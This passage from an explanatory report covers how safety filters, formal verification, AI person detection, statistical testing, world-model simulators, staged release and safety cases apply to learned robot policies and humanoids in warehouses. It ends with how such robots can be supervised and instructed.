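Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres from someone standing still, and the policy proposes moving towards them at 0.8 metres per second and sideways at 0.3. The filter slows the approach to 0.2 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed at 0.3, because that is the permitted movement closest to the proposal. A computer can solve this small optimisation problem in about a millisecond.

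The guarantee depends on the robot being able to do what the filter commands. A robot that approaches at 1 metre per second and then slows as the speed limit falls has to brake at 2 metres per second squared. Raising the gain to 5 would let it keep that speed until 0.7 metres away, but it would then have to brake at 5 metres per second squared. A bolted-down arm can't back away from someone who keeps walking towards it, and a humanoid in the middle of a step can't reverse immediately.

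### Filters on a robot arm

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier function to a VLA. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, first names the one object the arm is most likely to hit. Other software locates that object with depth cameras and draws an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper, and the barrier function keeps the two apart.

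To test this, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 of the simulated LIBERO tasks, either next to the target or in the arm's way. It has 32 scenarios, each run 50 times. Without the filter, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs. The filter raised this to 68.9% and increased task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Task success rose partly because an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides the object the arm is supposed to pick up.

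Most of the remaining collisions came from perception errors. Sometimes the vision-language model picked the wrong obstacle, or the software underestimated an obstacle's size. The filter also protected only the gripper, so the arm's elbow could still hit something.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It uses depth sensors to divide the surroundings into small cells and mark each one as free or occupied. The filter then computes h for all the free space at once by solving Poisson's equation. The solution is shaped like a membrane pinned at the obstacle surfaces and pushed up from below, so h is zero at those surfaces and positive everywhere between them. The filter applies the barrier rule at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object, with a safety margin to cover the gaps between points.

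Fine detail is slow to compute. Each update took 262 milliseconds with 1-centimetre cells throughout a 2.4-metre cube. It took 8.5 milliseconds with 1-centimetre cells only around the task and 3-centimetre cells elsewhere.

Wilkinson and colleagues ran both filters on SafeLIBERO with their own rules for counting collisions and successes, so their figures differ from those of Hu and colleagues.

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
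|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| π0.5 with VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| π0.5 with VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| π0.5 with VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but also completed fewer tasks, and the two were about equal at completing tasks safely. The researchers gave VLSA one advantage by specifying which obstacle to avoid instead of leaving the choice to a vision-language model. On tasks that vary the target object, VLPSA lowered π0.5's success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. The filter sometimes pushed the arm off its path, and the policy then tried to grab an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

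The researchers also tried VLPSA on a real arm trained on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations to put a banana in a bowl. In a cluttered scene, the unfiltered arm finished the job but hit several objects, while the filtered arm finished without touching them. In another trial, the filtered arm moved the banana twice while a person and a ball kept getting in its way. These trials were only demonstrations, and the paper gives no success or collision rate for them.

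The real arm's filter ran 150 times a second, using a map that it updated 40 times a second. It could therefore react to a hand while the policy was still carrying out movements based on an old image. This delay is one of the more worrying weaknesses of learned policies, and the filter addresses it without retraining.

### Proving that a small network is safe

A barrier function checks one movement at a time while the robot is running. Formal verification is meant to prove in advance that a controller will never choose a forbidden movement, whatever its input. Existing tools can do this only for small neural networks, and a VLA is far too large.

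*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) gets round this by splitting the controller in two. A large network turns the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A tiny second network, with two layers of 32 units, uses this list and readings from a safety sensor to choose the movement. In one task the sensor was a laser scanner that measured distances in 11 directions. A typical rule was that the robot must not drive forwards when an obstacle is close in front.

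The verifier examines only the tiny network, but it covers every list that the large network could send. If the rule holds for all of them, a misread image or instruction cannot make the robot break the rule. For an indoor robot running a small VLA, the verifier certified 91.2% of the possible inputs. For the remaining 8.8%, a runtime shield checks each movement and replaces any that would break a rule.

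The shield reduced the share of simulated runs with a violation from 2.7% to zero, while task success fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. In 18 runs, a real wheeled robot had five collisions without the shield and none with it. It reached its goal 11 times either way.

The certificate is weaker than a mathematical proof because it allows up to 0.5% of the certified inputs to be unsafe, and it holds with 99.99% confidence for the simulated robots and 97.6% for the real one. It also covers only the choice of movement, not how well the robot carries it out. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, Corsi and colleagues assumed that the walking controller would reliably complete each command. That assumption would leave out much of the danger for a humanoid on an oily floor.

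### When a correction confuses the policy

A safety filter can keep a robot from hitting anything and still stop it from doing its job. Hu and colleagues noticed that their filter sometimes lifted the arm over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the training data. This caused a distribution shift, and the policy then behaved erratically and never got back to the task.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested learned policies with and without a safety filter on a real arm. The two tasks were putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. Without a filter, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 hit the obstacle every time. With a filter, neither hit it, but π0.5 completed only 5% of its runs of each task and GR00T 40%.

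To fix this, the team varied the demonstrations without changing their total number. In one version the operators took curved or sideways routes with nothing in the way, and in another they went over an obstacle or passed it on the left or right. Success with the filter rose to between 65% and 90%, depending on the model, the task and the kind of demonstration. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but the improvement over 5% is too large to be due to chance.

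The varied demonstrations made the policy easier to correct, but the filter was still needed to prevent collisions. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of the sponge runs with familiar obstacles and in 35% to 50% of those with unfamiliar ones.

When the obstacle is a person, the robot could slow down or wait on its planned path. Huang and colleagues point out that such braking keeps the robot in familiar positions but cannot get it past something that stays in the way. A packer reaching across a table will usually be gone in a few seconds, but a box left there will stay. The robot may therefore do better to wait for people and go around objects.

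Developers who count only collisions will also miss the danger to whoever has to free a robot that gets stuck.

### What a filter cannot prevent

Even in simulation, where the sensors have no noise, VLPSA had a collision in 8.8% of runs. Some of these collisions arose partly from the way the simulator handles contact. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute others to objects that slipped in the gripper and to obstacles that no camera could see. On a factory floor, a filter would fail in the same way if a worker were kneeling behind a pallet, out of the cameras' view.

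The filter also has to ignore some objects, since an arm that avoided every object could never pick one up. VLPSA deletes the region around the target from its map. If a worker's fingers were on the rim of a tote that the robot was about to grasp, the filter might delete them from the map along with the tote. VLPSA also discards sensor readings very close to the arm, because most of them come from the arm itself, so a hand already resting there could disappear from the map too.

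The real arm's map was a cube 1.5 metres across. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would reach its centre from the edge in less than half a second. An arm may be able to stop or move away in that time, but a humanoid that needs two seconds to crouch cannot.

A collision-free rate of 91% is far below industrial reliability. If a person got in the robot's way once an hour and the filter failed 8.8% of the time, the robot would hit somebody about every 11 hours. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The two figures measure different things, because SafeLIBERO deliberately puts an obstacle in awkward places and contains no people, but the gap is too large for better tuning to close.

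A rated safety function also needs hardware that detects its own faults, and Wilkinson and colleagues timed their filter on an RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gaming. For now a filter makes more sense as an extra layer above a conventional stop, where it does not need a rating. If it prevents most close approaches, the stop will rarely have to act.

Many dangers do not depend on distance. A filter that only prevents collisions will let a robot put a power bank on a hot stove, as long as the arm doesn't hit anything. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass placed too near the edge of a table, which their safety sensors could not identify as a hazard.

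In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tried to make filters more flexible by letting users state a rule in words, such as "avoid the milk box". A neural network estimates whether a proposed movement will lead to a violation, and if so, the filter substitutes a safer movement. In a simulated task where the robot moved a block past obstacles, collisions fell from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. Giving the filter the exact positions of the objects left the collision rate at 46%, so poor vision was not the main problem in that task. The method does not guarantee safety, because the check is a learned network.

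The rules in these tests were still about which object to avoid or pick up. For spills, unstable stacks and similar dangers, a person or a system has to recognise the failure first. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether 11 vision-language models could tell when a robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The best one, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the failures. Several others classified nearly every scene as safe, the worst kind of error for a safety check. Newer models may do better, but they would have to be right almost every time for a filter to rely on them.

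### AI that detects people

A laser scanner can measure the distance to an object but usually can't tell whether it is a person or a trolley. Quartz (2026) reported that humanoid makers complain that existing safety systems freeze or slow a robot as soon as anyone comes near, so it can't pass someone a tool or help them carry something. A camera with a neural network can tell people from trolleys, so the robot can keep working beside a trolley and slow down for a person. But the network then becomes part of the safety function, and it is no easier to verify than a VLA.

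Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is designed to contain this second network as well. Its main computer runs the AI, while a "safety island" on the same chip, with its own power supply and clock, runs simpler software that controls what the robot is allowed to do. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of safety integrity level 3, which corresponds roughly to PL e. That rating measures how reliably the electronics work, not how often the AI fails to notice a person.

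One application uses cameras mounted around the building, in four stages:

1. A neural network finds people and vehicles in the camera images and tracks them.
2. A monitor looks for signs that the network may be unreliable, such as a blocked camera, a lost connection or lighting unlike that in the training data.
3. Another program combines the reports from different cameras and throws away any that are out of date.
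4. A set of fixed rules on the safety island tells the robot to stop, change speed or carry on.

NVIDIA's main example is a driverless forklift that loads lorry trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors wrongly detect walls and cargo as obstacles and keep stopping it. When the cameras show that the loading area is empty, Halos temporarily switches off, or "mutes", the forklift's onboard safety system. It switches the system back on when a worker enters the area or the monitor finds a problem with the images.

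An AI detector that can only slow or stop a robot may cause needless stops, but it leaves the other protections in place. In the trailer example, the detector can cause the forklift's own sensors to be muted, so they will not protect a worker the cameras overlook. The monitor helps when the image is dark or blocked, but it may not detect that the network has missed one person in a clear image. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has examined the safety concept, but NVIDIA's announcement gives no figure for how often the system misses people.

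The cameras' miss rate would have to be extremely low. If a worker entered the loading area once an hour and the cameras missed one entry in 10,000, the system would fail a hundred times as often as PL d allows. Two detectors that each missed one person in 1,000 could together miss only one in a million, but only if their errors were unrelated, and two cameras looking through the same steam will tend to miss the same person.

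It therefore helps to combine detectors that work in different ways. The German research organisation Fraunhofer does this in its PROTECT system, which uses AI and fixed rules to distinguish people from driverless vehicles and adds conventional motion detection. The robot runs at full speed near a vehicle and slows when a person approaches.

Standards for such systems are still at an early stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers both AI inside a safety function, such as a person detector, and conventional safety functions around a machine that AI controls. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, still in development, will be a technical specification, which can set requirements. NVIDIA sells AI safety hardware and says it leads the work on TS 22440, so it is helping to decide what such hardware must do.

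Many of the filters described above also rely partly on AI. VLSA uses a vision-language model to choose the obstacle, and VLPSA uses a neural network to find the object that the arm may touch. Their barrier functions are simple enough to check, but some of the inputs come from networks that are too complex to check.

Agility is building NVIDIA's computer and software into the system that detects people around Digit. The company is also using an NVIDIA laboratory to inspect Digit's safety software and AI components against standards including TR 5469, before an outside body decides on certification.

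### Should AI be responsible for safety?

Michael Bearman rejects this direction. In July 2026 he argued in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that AI may choose a robot's route but must not decide whether the robot stops before it reaches a worker. He wrote that an AI system cannot be truly fail-safe because nobody fully understands how it will behave in unusual situations. He wants a separate layer that monitors distance and speed by fixed rules and works even when the AI is wrong. He compared an AI system's mistakes to a chatbot's invented facts, but said they matter far more when the AI controls a 3,000-pound (1,360-kilogram) vehicle.

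Bearman is chief legal and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which sells mobile warehouse robots, according to EHS Today's *Michael Bearman*. His rule suits the company's wheeled vehicles, which can stop and stay stopped.

NVIDIA takes nearly the opposite view and calls AI-driven safety "the key" to robots that leave their cages. Agility also wants robots to work outside cages, which it is attempting with Digit 5. Its then product chief, Melonee Wise, said in 2025 that the industry would be stuck until humanoids could leave the workcell, Tech Briefs reported.

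Factories already run robot arms without fences, using scanners that keep the robot at a distance from people or force limits that make contact harmless, so the makers overstate their case if they mean that all work without barriers needs AI. Those methods aren't enough when a robot is too heavy for harmless contact and has to reach for things that people are also touching. In that situation a distance sensor can't distinguish the hand from the tote, so the choice is between AI detection and keeping people away.

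Bearman's own example shows a limit of fixed rules. In 2018 a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. He cites the case to argue for a risk assessment at every site, which might well have caught the problem. The distance and speed checks he wants in every robot would not have, because the danger came from the can's contents rather than from the robot moving too fast or too close to people.

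His argument about muting is stronger. The makers' strongest argument is that conventional sensors stop robots too often, which lowers productivity. But that doesn't justify accepting an unknown rate of missed people, at least until somebody has measured the rate. Using AI to slow the robot early, with a conventional scanner as a backup at closer range, would recover some of the lost time without removing any protection.

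That compromise works best for wheeled robots. An independent layer can send a two-legged robot a command to crouch, but the controller that carries out the command is often a learned policy too.

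## How much testing would show that a policy is safe enough?

Where a separate safety layer cannot take over, somebody has to show that the learned policy itself rarely does anything dangerous. The obvious way is to run the policy many times and count the failures, which works well for common failures but very badly for rare ones.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its trials and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen none can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5%. The highest failure rate still possible is therefore:

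p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a robot completes every trial without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. Fifty trials is a respectable number in robotics research, yet a robot that drops one box in 50 on average has about a 36% chance of completing all 50 without a drop.

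The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If dangerous events happen at random and at a constant rate, it takes about 3 million hours without one to show that the rate is below one in a million hours. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would take just over four years to reach that total. A single event would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or six and a half years. Even if nothing dangerous happened in Digit's 65,000 hours, they would show only that such events occur less than once in about 22,000 hours.

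The 95% is a level of confidence, which *CORE-RL* (2026) distinguishes from the failure rate someone will accept. Showing the same one-in-a-million rate with 99% confidence would take 4.6 million hours of testing.

PL d also allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. But it applies to safety functions, and many of a task policy's mistakes hurt nobody, so the comparison shows only the scale of the problem. Engineers calculate a PL from failure data for switches, relays and other parts, and from how well the circuit detects its own faults, rather than by running a machine for 3 million hours. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates to put into such a calculation.

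The arithmetic also overstates the evidence for safety, because real trials are rarely independent. Fifty trials in one afternoon, with the same totes and light, show little about how the robot will behave on a winter morning. Gao and colleagues add that a long trial still counts as one trial, however many movements the robot makes in it.

### Every change restarts the count

A test result applies to the task, place and software that the testers used. Suppose a company wants to show that its robot fails at most 1% of the time at each of ten tasks in each of five warehouses. It would need to run 299 trials without a failure for each combination of task and warehouse. The hours below assume that each trial takes five minutes, including putting everything back.

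| What the company tests | Trials without a failure | Robot-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one warehouse, one software version | 299 | 25 |
| Ten tasks | 2,990 | 249 |
| Ten tasks in five warehouses | 14,950 | 1,246 |
| The same, for 12 monthly updates | 179,400 | 14,950 |

A large company could do this much testing, but a 1% failure rate that is tolerable when a robot handles pillows is too high when it lifts castings above someone's head. Frequent updates leave too little time to demonstrate much lower rates. With a new version every month, 100 robots together collect about 60,000 hours on each version, enough to show a rate below one failure in 20,000 hours. Showing a rate below one in a million hours would take 5,000 robots a full month, by which time the company would be replacing the version they had tested.

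Minor updates can have large effects, so the company can't always rely on evidence from before an update. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which developers compressed the OpenVLA model to save memory. Storing its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 lowered its success rate on a real robot from 71.3% to 58.1%, apparently because the compressed network ran more slowly. Storing them in 4 bits left the rate at 71.9%.

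A fenced welding robot escapes most of this burden, because a new welding program does not change the fence.

### Comparing policies on real robots

Most research on evaluation is about how to tell which of two policies is better, and even that takes more trials than researchers usually run. Gao and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 356 trials of each policy to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. At five minutes a trial, testing both policies takes about 59 hours. With only 20 trials each, the worse policy will often score higher by luck.

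In one of the most careful comparisons, Toyota Research Institute (TRI) tested policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations against policies trained for a single task (*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, TRI LBM Team, 2025). The policies controlled two robot arms at a table in jobs such as coring an apple and setting a breakfast tray. The operators didn't know which policy was running, so their hopes couldn't favour one. They ran every policy once from each starting position, using an overlaid photograph to put the objects back in the same places. The order was random so that a change in the light wouldn't favour one policy for long.

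The team ran 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, 1,800 in all, and more than 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained policies did better on average after the team trained them further on the task being tested. The team could detect many of the differences only because it ran so many trials, and it warned that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

The scoring would not be accurate enough for a safety test. Other people rechecked about 27% of the trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of them. Disagreement at that rate hardly matters for policies that succeed about half the time, but it would hide a failure rate of one in a thousand. After the evaluation, the team also discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team checked the effect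 in a smaller simulated experiment. That was reasonable for research, but a maker relying on those trials to protect people would have had to run them again.

Researchers can save trials by stopping as soon as the result is clear. Doing this informally is risky, because a researcher who keeps adding trials until the new policy is ahead may just be waiting for a lucky run. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that accounts for repeated checks of the results. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

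N-SCORE, its successor, also counts partial progress, so a policy that completes 90% of a task scores higher than one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an evidence score of 1 and multiply it after each pair of trials by:

1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the progress of the new and old policies, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop when the score reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better. With a constant weight of 0.5, eight complete wins in a row would be enough to stop, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. The method reduced testing by up to 70% compared with a fixed number of trials.

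*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to many policies at once. It gives more trials to pairs of policies that are hard to separate, and can use simulator results to decide where to begin. A bad simulator wastes some trials but does not raise the limit on the chance of a wrong ranking.

These savings don't apply when testing for rare dangers. A tester can stop early when one policy is clearly ahead, but has no justification for stopping early when the dangerous event hasn't happened yet. Even the better of two policies may be too dangerous to use.

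*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) makes the tests more varied. Evaluators at seven institutions chose their own scenes and tasks and ran two policies on each, one after the other, without knowing which was which. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The ranking from the 612 paired comparisons matched the full results better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

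However, a ranking does not give a success rate for any particular job, and the method assumes that every policy is already safe to run. Automation can supply many more trials of one job. In AutoEval, described by Gao and colleagues, a robot resets its own scene and a neural network scores the result. One robot completed about 850 trials a day at a drawer task, with three human interventions in 24 hours. A day with no recorded failures would show a failure rate below about 0.35%, but only if the scoring were nearly perfect. Each scoring network had to be more than 95% accurate before it was used, which could still mean dozens of wrong scores a day.

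TRI and RoboArena both tested robot arms doing tasks at tables, so their results aren't evidence about a humanoid losing its balance or what happens when somebody walks up to it.

### Simulators and learned world models

Developers should not use a person's real hand to test whether a robot arm avoids hands. A simulator removes that danger and costs much less per trial, but its results are useful only if they match what happens in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that realistic images are not enough and that developers have to compare the same policies in simulation and on real robots.

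The newest simulators are learned world models, neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras would show next. The network receives the current images and the movement the policy has chosen, and generates new images. The policy uses those to choose its next movement, and the cycle repeats without a physical robot.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), Google DeepMind built such a simulator from its video generator, Veo. The team tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a pair of robot arms and compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions well, but the success rates it predicted were too low. When the team edited the scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause more trouble than a new background, which would cause more trouble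 than clutter.

Each episode lasted only eight seconds, far less time than a warehouse job takes. The simulator also simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Later world models have also ranked policies well. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced RoboArena's tests of eight policies in 100 hours on a graphics processor, and the ranking closely matched the real one. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies. But these samples are small. *RoboLab* (2026), a conventional simulator, put four policies in the same order as RoboArena, but a random guess would have a one-in-24 chance of doing the same. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that a video model clearly misranked policies in more varied settings. *Reading, Writing,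 Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also warns that a simulator that works for familiar policies may fail for a new one that moves into situations the simulator has not learned.

World models are much less reliable about individual trials. The best one tested in *WorldLine* (2026) gave the right result, success or failure, about 74% of the time. A ranking of policies can still be correct despite many such errors if they affect all policies equally, but an engineer who wants to know whether a particular movement will hit someone cannot rely on the errors averaging out.

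The errors can also make a robot look safer than it is. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models tended to show a robot completing its task after a failed grasp. Its own model cut the average error in success rates, measured against another simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Policies also scored slightly too high in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) but too low in Google DeepMind's, so there is no standard correction.

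Conventional simulators calculate physics instead of generating video, but they are also incomplete. *RoboColiseum* (2026) compares real and simulated scores for 22 combinations of robot and task. Part of its simulator does not pass contact forces back to the model of the robot, and those forces matter when an arm presses against a person.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a world model should reproduce a policy's risks as well as its success rate and ranking. The risks are much harder to check than the other two. If a policy grabbed somebody's hand once in 10,000 trials, 1,600 real trials would have only about a 15% chance of including one such case. A developer could not tell from those trials whether the simulator got such cases right.

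### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its time on situations that the robot handles well. A tester can learn more by looking for trouble.

In an invented example, a worker is kneeling behind a pallet in one of every 10,000 approaches a robot makes, and the robot hits the worker in 2% of those cases. A tester who simulates ordinary approaches will see a collision about once in 500,000 trials, whereas one who simulates only kneeling workers will see one about every 50. Multiplying the 2% by the frequency of kneeling workers gives the overall rate. This technique is called importance sampling. It underestimates the rate if workers kneel more often than the tester thinks, and it leaves out every danger that nobody thought to simulate.

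Search programs can find some of those dangers by varying the lighting, positions and timing until the robot fails. *ROBOGATE* (2026) looks for the conditions in which a policy succeeds only half the time and concentrates its tests there. It also sets standards that a policy must meet before use, including a grasp success rate of at least 92%, a drop rate of at most 3% and no collisions. How strict the collision standard is depends on the number of trials, because a policy with no collisions in 100 ordinary trials could still have a collision rate of 3%.

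Google DeepMind's team used its Veo simulator to search for unsafe behaviour. The team used a language model to help choose scenes with a hazard that a robot could recognise only by considering both the image and the instruction. In one simulated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand as it moved towards the block. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so with scissors still inside. The team then set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

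One clear failure that testers can repeat on a real robot is enough to show that the policy needs a correction or a barrier. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the policy is safe, because the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

Another kind of test checks whether a model can recognize danger. ASIMOV, a set of questions about images and written scenarios, draws partly on hospital injury reports. For example, a model might be given a picture of a kitchen and have to judge whether an action would be safe. ASIMOV-2.0 adds videos and questions about physical limits. These tests cover far more hazards than anyone could stage with a robot.

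These tests are limited because no robot moves. As the Gemini Robotics Team notes, a model receives the material and answers, so the test does not show what a policy would do several movements later. A model may correctly answer that scissors can break a screen, while the policy that controls the arm still closes the laptop on them. HazardArena, which runs policies on pairs of safe and dangerous tasks, comes closer to testing behaviour.

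Cheap tests are still useful for rejecting bad policies before they reach a robot. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, from human observers to a policy's own estimate of its uncertainty. It found that the cheaper and faster methods were generally less trustworthy. A company that relies on a cheap method therefore has to check its results regularly against real trials.

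### Releasing robots in stages

No amount of testing before deployment will cover everything that happens in a warehouse. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) says that training can't cover everything either, and concludes that safety work must continue while robots are in use. Koetsier (2026) adds in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot will handle the rare, confusing situations that determine whether it is safe around people.

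A staged release collects this evidence while limiting the harm from mistakes. RoboArena does this on a small scale by having a trained evaluator try a new policy in a few scenes, ready to step in, before other institutions run it. A maker of warehouse robots might first run them behind a fence, then run a few slowly among trained staff, and only then allow higher speeds and more people.

The number of robots a company adds at each step matters. Suppose ten robots work behind a fence for 30 days at 20 hours a day, and sensors record no movement that would have hit a person outside the fence. After those 6,000 hours, the true rate could still be one such movement in 2,000 hours. If the company then released 100 robots into the open, together they would work 2,000 hours a day. The evidence would be consistent with one dangerous movement a day, though there would not always be a person in the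 way.

Robots tested behind fences may also behave differently once people are around, because people block their view, move their totes and stand in their path. Testing with dummies helps, but dummies don't reach into a tote at the last moment. The first stages without fences therefore need other protections, such as low speeds, light loads and conventional stops, to make early mistakes harmless. Near misses provide evidence long before there are enough injuries to count.

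*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) proposes proving safety gradually, partly because strict approval before use is costly and slows improvements. This argument has some merit for software that changes every month. But workers at the first sites bear more of the risk than later workers, so a maker should not use gradual proof as a reason to skip tests that it could have run without workers present.

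### What a safety case can replace

A safety case is a structured argument that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends safety cases for robots and points to existing methods, including Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams the argument, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous systems.

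Its great advantage is that several modest claims can add up to a strong one. A wheeled robot that moves totes might have a case like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy heads for a person at most once in 100 hours | 300 hours of trials with dummies and no such movement | A new version of the policy |
| The independent stop fails at most once in 10,000 times when needed | 30,000 successful stops on a test rig, and failure data for its parts | A heavier load, worn brakes or an oily floor |
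| The robot hits a person at most once in a million hours | The two claims above, multiplied together | Situations in which both protections fail |

The 30,000 stops would take 83 hours at ten seconds each. Testing the complete robot to the same standard would take 3 million hours. If the company has 95% confidence in each of the first two claims, it can have at least 90% confidence in the third.

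The multiplication works only if the failures are unrelated. Suppose that in one of every ten cases where the policy sends the robot toward a person, the person is kneeling where neither the policy nor the stop's sensors can detect them. The robot would then hit somebody about once in 1,000 hours, a thousand times the rate in the table. Much of the work in a good safety case is looking for such shared causes.

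The safety argument for a two-legged robot is harder to split into parts. A fall can begin when nobody is near, and stopping the robot will not keep it upright. Its maker has to show directly that falls are rare, or keep people away. If somebody stands within reach of a fall only 1% of the time, one fall in 10,000 hours would put a person in danger once in a million hours. Showing that falls are that rare takes 30,000 hours without one, which 100 robots could collect in 15 days. Digit's 65,000 hours would be more than enough if they included no falls and the later robots and software balanced at least as well as the earlier ones. The result would no longer apply if the customer let people work beside the robot all day.

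*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* therefore treats the safety case as a document to be updated as the robot changes. The document should record which grippers, sensors, objects and workplaces the tests covered. After an incident or a change of hardware, the company has to decide which claims still hold and repeat the tests for those that don't. An update to the tote robot's policy would require another 300 hours of trials but would not affect the brake tests.

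A safety case can replace millions of hours of testing the whole robot, but it must still include any measurement that its claims depend on. For example, if a forklift relies on NVIDIA's Halos to detect people, its safety case will lack support for its most important step unless it includes a measurement of how often the system misses them.

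## Who can supervise each kind of robot, and how?

Tests cannot find every fault in advance, so someone has to notice when a robot in use goes wrong and be able to intervene. This is much easier with a robot that does one job behind a fence.

### One cycle, one gate and one key

A welding cell repeats the same cycle all day, so its operators learn how it should look and sound. They notice when a clamp closes late or the arm pauses in the wrong place. The fence and interlocks work whether or not anyone is watching, so nobody's safety depends on how quickly the operators notice a fault.

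Supervising a robot cell mostly means controlling who goes in. One named technician takes the key to the mode selector, or padlocks the power switch, and keeps the key until everyone is out. If a person could reach the robot before it stops, the European Union's new Machinery Regulation also requires a gate that stays locked until the danger has passed.

Controlling entry to a machine doesn't always prevent injuries. In February 2019, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser went into a machine and closed the interlocked door. The robot arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. An interlock detects whether the door is shut, but not whether someone is inside. If the robot can't run without a key, a worker can prevent this kind of accident by carrying the key while inside.

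### Who may instruct the robot?

A general-purpose robot working in the open has no gate. SHRM's *Robotic Systems Compel OSHA to Consider Revising Lockout/Tagout Standard* says that shutting down mobile robots is more complex than locking out a standalone machine. The person responsible for the robot may be in another building, and several people may be able to instruct it. If a packer asks it to hand over a tote and a shift manager then uses a tablet to send it to another aisle, a robot that always obeys the latest instruction may turn away while the packer is reaching for the tote.

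The Machinery Regulation requires that when a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for their stop controls. The same principle suits a robot that takes spoken instructions. Anyone nearby should be able to stop it, but only one person or program at a time should be able to move it.

*NavGPT-3* (2026) describes a control system for robots that navigate by instruction, and shows how software can enforce this. Only one operation at a time has permission to move the robot, and each permission has a version number. If the manager pauses the robot, the number goes up, say from 7 to 8. A slow AI model may still send a movement command that it began calculating before the pause, but the robot ignores that command because it is numbered 7. To resume, the system has to clear the stop, update its information about the surroundings and issue a new permission.

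The robot also needs a way to identify who is speaking. Otherwise a visitor or a voice from a loudspeaker could send it across the warehouse.

### Can people tell what it will do next?

Someone who walks past the same welding robot every day knows where its arm will go next, but a general-purpose robot may reach for a tote, turn round or walk off. A bystander who has not heard its instructions has to guess what it will do.

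Roboticists call a movement legible if an observer can work out its goal early. If two bins stand side by side, an arm that takes the shortest path may look the same for either bin until the last moment. An arm that curves towards the correct bin from the start shows its target sooner, though the movement is slightly longer. Lights and sounds can also help, and Agility says Digit 5 uses both before it moves.

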